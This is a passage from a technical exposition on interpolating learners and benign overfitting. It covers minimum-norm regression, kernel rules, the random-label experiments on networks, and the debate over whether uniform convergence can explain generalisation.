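Suppose again that every label is +1 with probability 0.9. A training label of −1 can outweigh the others only within a distance of about 1/(1.6 n ln n) of its point. There are about 0.1n such labels, so the rule predicts −1 on roughly 0.125/ln n of the interval. Its risk is about 0.114 with 1,000 examples and 0.107 with a million. The Bayes risk is 0.1, and the risk of the one-nearest-neighbour rule is 0.18.

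This convergence is very slow, but other interpolating rules are much faster. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, give each training input within a distance h of x the weight (‖x − Xᵢ‖/h)⁻ᵃ, with a below d/2, and ignore the rest. They assume that the density of the inputs is bounded above and below and that the regression function has smoothness β. For β = 1, this means that it changes by at most a constant times the distance. If h shrinks like n^(−1/(2β+d)), the expected squared error is at most a constant times

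n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

which is the best possible rate for such functions. With one input variable and β = 1, a thousand times more data divides this bound by a hundred.

The proof bounds the squared bias by a multiple of h^(2β) and the variance by a multiple of 1/(nhᵈ), as for ordinary averages over nearby inputs. The condition a < d/2 keeps the average squared weight finite but excludes the Hilbert kernel, for which a = d. The learner still has to choose h to balance bias against variance, as with the cell size in a histogram rule.

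*Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extends the consistency result to curved spaces. On a sphere, the rule is equivalent to a weighted vote among infinitely many classifiers built on random partitions.

### Minimum-norm linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y by a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If there are more coefficients than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them,

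θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists the training labels. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to this solution if it starts at zero.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) determined when this solution predicts well despite fitting the noise. A small example shows how it can. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, where x₁ and the noise each have variance 1, and the inputs also include p irrelevant coordinates, each with variance 1/p. All these variables are independent and Gaussian. The lowest possible risk under squared error is 1.

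With 100 examples and p = 10,000, the minimum-norm solution gives x₁ a coefficient close to 1 and uses the weak coordinates to fit the noise. For each training example, it adds a multiple of that example's weak coordinates to their coefficients, in proportion to the example's noise. When these added coefficients are multiplied by the same example's weak coordinates, the 10,000 products all have the same sign and add up to the noise. At a new input, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error with variance of about 100/10,000 = 0.01. Estimating the coefficient of x₁ adds about 0.01 more, so the risk is about 1.02.

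| Weak coordinates | Excess risk with 100 examples |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 |

In general, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and define two effective ranks:

rₖ = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with each sum over i > k.

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and are smaller otherwise. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant. Bartlett and colleagues prove that noise with variance σ² raises the expected risk, up to constant factors, by

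σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The first term is the error from estimating the k* strong directions, and the second is the error from fitting noise with the weak ones. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, if b is at most 100, then k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.01.

The ratio r₀/n must also be small, so that the weak coordinates don't fit too much of the signal. If their total variance were 1,000 instead of 1, they would fit most of the signal along with the noise. The coefficient of x₁ would shrink to about 0.09, and the excess risk would be above 0.8.

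These conditions are hard to meet for a fixed distribution in an infinite-dimensional space. If the variances λₖ are proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), the excess risk tends to zero as n grows only when α = 1 and β > 1. Many more patterns of variances meet the conditions if the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample size.

Choosing the shortest solution is essential. In the same example, we can set the coefficient of x₁ to −1 and let the 10,000 weak coordinates fit whatever remains. This solution also fits all 100 examples exactly, but its squared length is about 500, compared with 100 for the shortest solution. Its excess risk is about 4.05, which is worse than the excess risk of 1 from predicting 0 for every input.

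The shortest solution is not always the best. Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, identify problems where it is arbitrarily worse than another interpolating solution that a learner could compute without knowing the true coefficients or the noise. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other measures of length and to non-Gaussian inputs. For the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

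According to *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026), changing the variances in some directions cannot by itself make interpolation harmful unless the number of those directions is proportional to n. The minimum-norm solution can also predict well without being stable. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one example may change the solution noticeably, but mostly in directions that hardly affect predictions.

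### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning rules by the limit of their expected risk as the sample grows:

- *Benign* overfitting means that the limit is the Bayes risk.
- *Tempered* overfitting means that the limit is above the Bayes risk but below the risk of random guessing.
- *Catastrophic* overfitting means that the rule ends up no better than random guessing or, in regression, that its risk grows without limit.

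One nearest neighbour is tempered because, in the information terms of *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), it passes on all the label noise it stores. Mallinar and colleagues describe their list of types of overfitting as exhaustive, but it omits the worst minimisers over all measurable functions. With 10% label noise, these can have a risk of 0.9, far worse than guessing.

Kernel regression can show all three kinds of behaviour. It predicts with a weighted sum of identical bumps, one centred on each training input, and is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression in a space that is usually infinite-dimensional. If the variances in that space fall like i^(−α) for some α > 1, Mallinar and colleagues calculate that the risk tends to ασ². The Laplace kernel, whose bumps have a sharp peak, has α = 1 + 1/d, so overfitting is tempered and becomes milder as the input dimension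 d grows. The Gaussian kernel has smooth bumps, which make the variances fall much faster and overfitting catastrophic. Adding a fixed penalty on the length of the coefficient vector makes either kernel benign, but the rule then no longer interpolates.

For a specific kernel, the formula ασ² is only approximate, because its derivation treats the kernel's features as Gaussian. For the Laplace kernel with one input variable, it gives a limiting risk of 2σ², but the actual value is 5σ²/3. In the limit, the rule joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At a random position between two points, the noise in the prediction has an average variance of 2σ²/3, and the noise in the new label adds σ². Overfitting is tempered whether the limiting risk is 2σ² or 5σ²/3.

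Mallinar and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted all the labels were tempered. Their error on correctly labelled test images rose roughly in step with the proportion of flipped labels, and larger samples did not remove it. In similar experiments on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, networks came close to benign behaviour if training stopped early. A network typically learns the underlying pattern before it fits the noise, so stopping early avoids much of the harm, but the resulting network does not minimise the training error.

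Most proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks assume that the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) studies inputs of fixed dimension, which is often more realistic, and finds that fitting noise then makes predictions worse, even as the number of examples grows. This agrees with the experiments on networks better than the benign results do.

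### Networks that fit random labels

Much of this work responded to experiments that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then trained the same networks with the same settings after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives results for a small version of the Inception network, which has about 1.65 million weights, and for a simpler network with three layers of 512 units.

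| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three layers | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so the networks' test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. They had memorised the training labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

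Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual measures of capacity cannot explain why these networks predict well on real images. A bound based on Rademacher complexity, for example, is useless for a class that fits random labels. Yet with true labels, Inception's test accuracy was only about 14 percentage points below its training accuracy. Explicit regularisation did not explain this small gap either, since removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%.

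These results are consistent with the fundamental theorem, which concerns guarantees that hold for all distributions at once, while the experiments measured performance on one distribution of images. The experiments with true labels do not show benign overfitting in the strict sense, because those labels contain little noise. When Zhang and colleagues made a growing proportion of the labels random, the networks still fitted them all, but the test error rose steadily.

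### The dispute over uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to the functions that training produces on real data. They first trained networks on handwritten digits with samples of different sizes. As the sample size n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds that depend on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

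They then constructed a linear classifier for which every two-sided bound fails. Each input has a signal part, 2Yu, where Y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and D independent Gaussian noise coordinates, each with variance 32/D. The learning rule takes one step of gradient descent from zero, which sums the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the classifier's score in favour of the correct label, while the noise adds a random amount with variance 1,024n/D. If D = 1,000n, this variance is about 1, and the classifier errs on only about 0.004% of new inputs. A training input's own noise adds about 32 in favour of the correct label, so the training error is zero.

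If we reverse the signs of all the noise coordinates in the sample and keep the labels, each input's own noise contributes about −32. This outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered sample is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Almost every classifier the rule produces therefore has a low risk, but also an empirical risk of 1 on some ordinary sample. Any uniform bound on the absolute gap between risk and empirical risk must then be close to 1, even if we discard an improbable set of samples and all the classifiers the rule would produce from them.

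A neural network behaved the same way in their experiments. They drew inputs from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. The test error fell as the sample grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

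In both examples, the large gap is harmless because empirical risk is far above risk. Nagarajan and Kolter state this limitation, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that no one-sided version of their result is possible. If every classifier in the reduced class has risk below ε, its risk cannot exceed its empirical risk by more than ε. This trivial bound doesn't explain why the classifiers predict well, because it assumes that they do.

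Nagarajan and Kolter reply that the standard techniques all bound the gap in both directions, at least implicitly. The examples show that these techniques can fail, but not that they always fail for deep networks. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates the result by calling it a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set "must be vacuous in deep learning".

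Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) defend the technique in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the learned function f with a surrogate g that fits the training data less closely, and write the expected gap as

E[R(f) − Rₙ(f)] = E[R(f) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + E[Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(f)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, and the possible surrogates may form a much smaller class than the possible learned functions. For minimum-norm regression, they take as the surrogate the solution that the same rule would return if the labels had no noise. No learner can compute it, but it is still useful in a proof. Negrea and colleagues prove uniform convergence for these surrogates under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. (They had originally claimed slightly weaker conditions, until Alexander Tsigler found an error.)

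Their second example resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of bits, and the rule errs only on the complement of a training string, in which every bit is flipped. With 1,000 examples and 40 bits, its risk is below one in a billion, but it gets almost every string in the complemented sample wrong. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and averages over all the ways of filling them in. If k = 20, the surrogate's expected error on the complemented sample is about one in a million. Uniform convergence over the surrogates then bounds the original rule's expected gap by about 0.007.

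This reply does not restore the original method, because the other two terms need separate arguments. In the regression example, the training error of the surrogate tends to σ², and uniform convergence does not help explain that. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) instead considers only functions that fit the sample exactly and whose coefficient vectors are not too long. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, uniform convergence over this smaller set is enough to prove benign overfitting. Unlike a class of finite VC dimension, this set depends on the sample, so the learner cannot specify it before seeing the data.

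### Preferences within a large class

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theory that predates deep learning already explains these results. A learner can keep a very flexible class but prefer some of its functions to others, which Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*. For example, we can fit a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases steeply with the degree of each term. The fitted polynomial is close to a straight line if the data lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson reports that Gaussian processes, a much older method than deep learning, reproduce the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found with partly random labels.

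The theory Wilson has in mind includes the bound behind structural risk minimisation over single functions. At confidence 1 − δ, its penalty for a function f with prior weight P(f) is √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). Giving each function with a b-bit description the weight 2⁻ᵇ makes the penalty small for functions with short descriptions. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a classifier that makes no training errors and has a 4,000-bit description has a risk of at most about 0.17. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound above 1. Unlike the capacity of the class, the bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned from one that has memorised. Wilson cites a guarantee of this general kind for a network with millions of weights, whose error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6% with 95% confidence.

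This does not explain benign overfitting in the strict sense, because fitting noise exactly takes too many bits. Suppose a random 10% of the training labels are wrong in a two-label problem. A classifier that fits them all must encode which ones are wrong, so under any prior ln(1/P(f)) is on average at least about 0.33n. The penalty therefore stays at about 0.40 or more, however large the sample. A sharper bound for functions with zero training error still gives about 0.28, while a benign rule's risk tends to 0.1. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, for models that can fit noise but generalise well on structured data, and the bound does explain how that is possible.

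Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticise explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that these explanations use "simplicity" to mean properties such as a small norm or a short description, but lack a theorem comparable to the classical one about the simplicity of a class.

Wilson's theorem, like the other SRM guarantees, would be just as valid for a prior that favoured long descriptions. Favouring short descriptions helps with photographs because good classifiers of photographs happen to have short descriptions, which is a fact about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that simplicity alone does not guarantee good predictions.

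### Arbitrary and particular minimisers

The argument against ERM over very large classes shows that some minimisers predict badly, which is consistent with the results on interpolating rules, since those show that a particular minimiser predicts well under stated conditions. As with the nearest-neighbour vote, reversing the Hilbert kernel rule's predictions away from the training inputs leaves the fit perfect, but the risk then tends to 1 − R_B instead of the Bayes risk R_B.

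But the results weaken the advice to restrict the class. If the distribution is suitable, a learner who chooses which of the equally well-fitting rules to use can predict well even with a class that can memorise the sample. However, the learner has no guarantee that covers every distribution.

For neural networks, the training procedure selects among rules that fit the data equally well, and researchers have often attributed good generalisation to special properties of gradient descent. Wilson argues that these properties are not necessary. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found some with low training error, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. He suggests that weights that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that overfit.

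*Deep lifts* (2026) supports this view by proving that networks that fit their data can generalise even with a very crude optimiser. But if a constant fraction of the labels is corrupted, its bound on the risk no longer tends to zero and instead levels off at a value proportional to that fraction, as in tempered overfitting.
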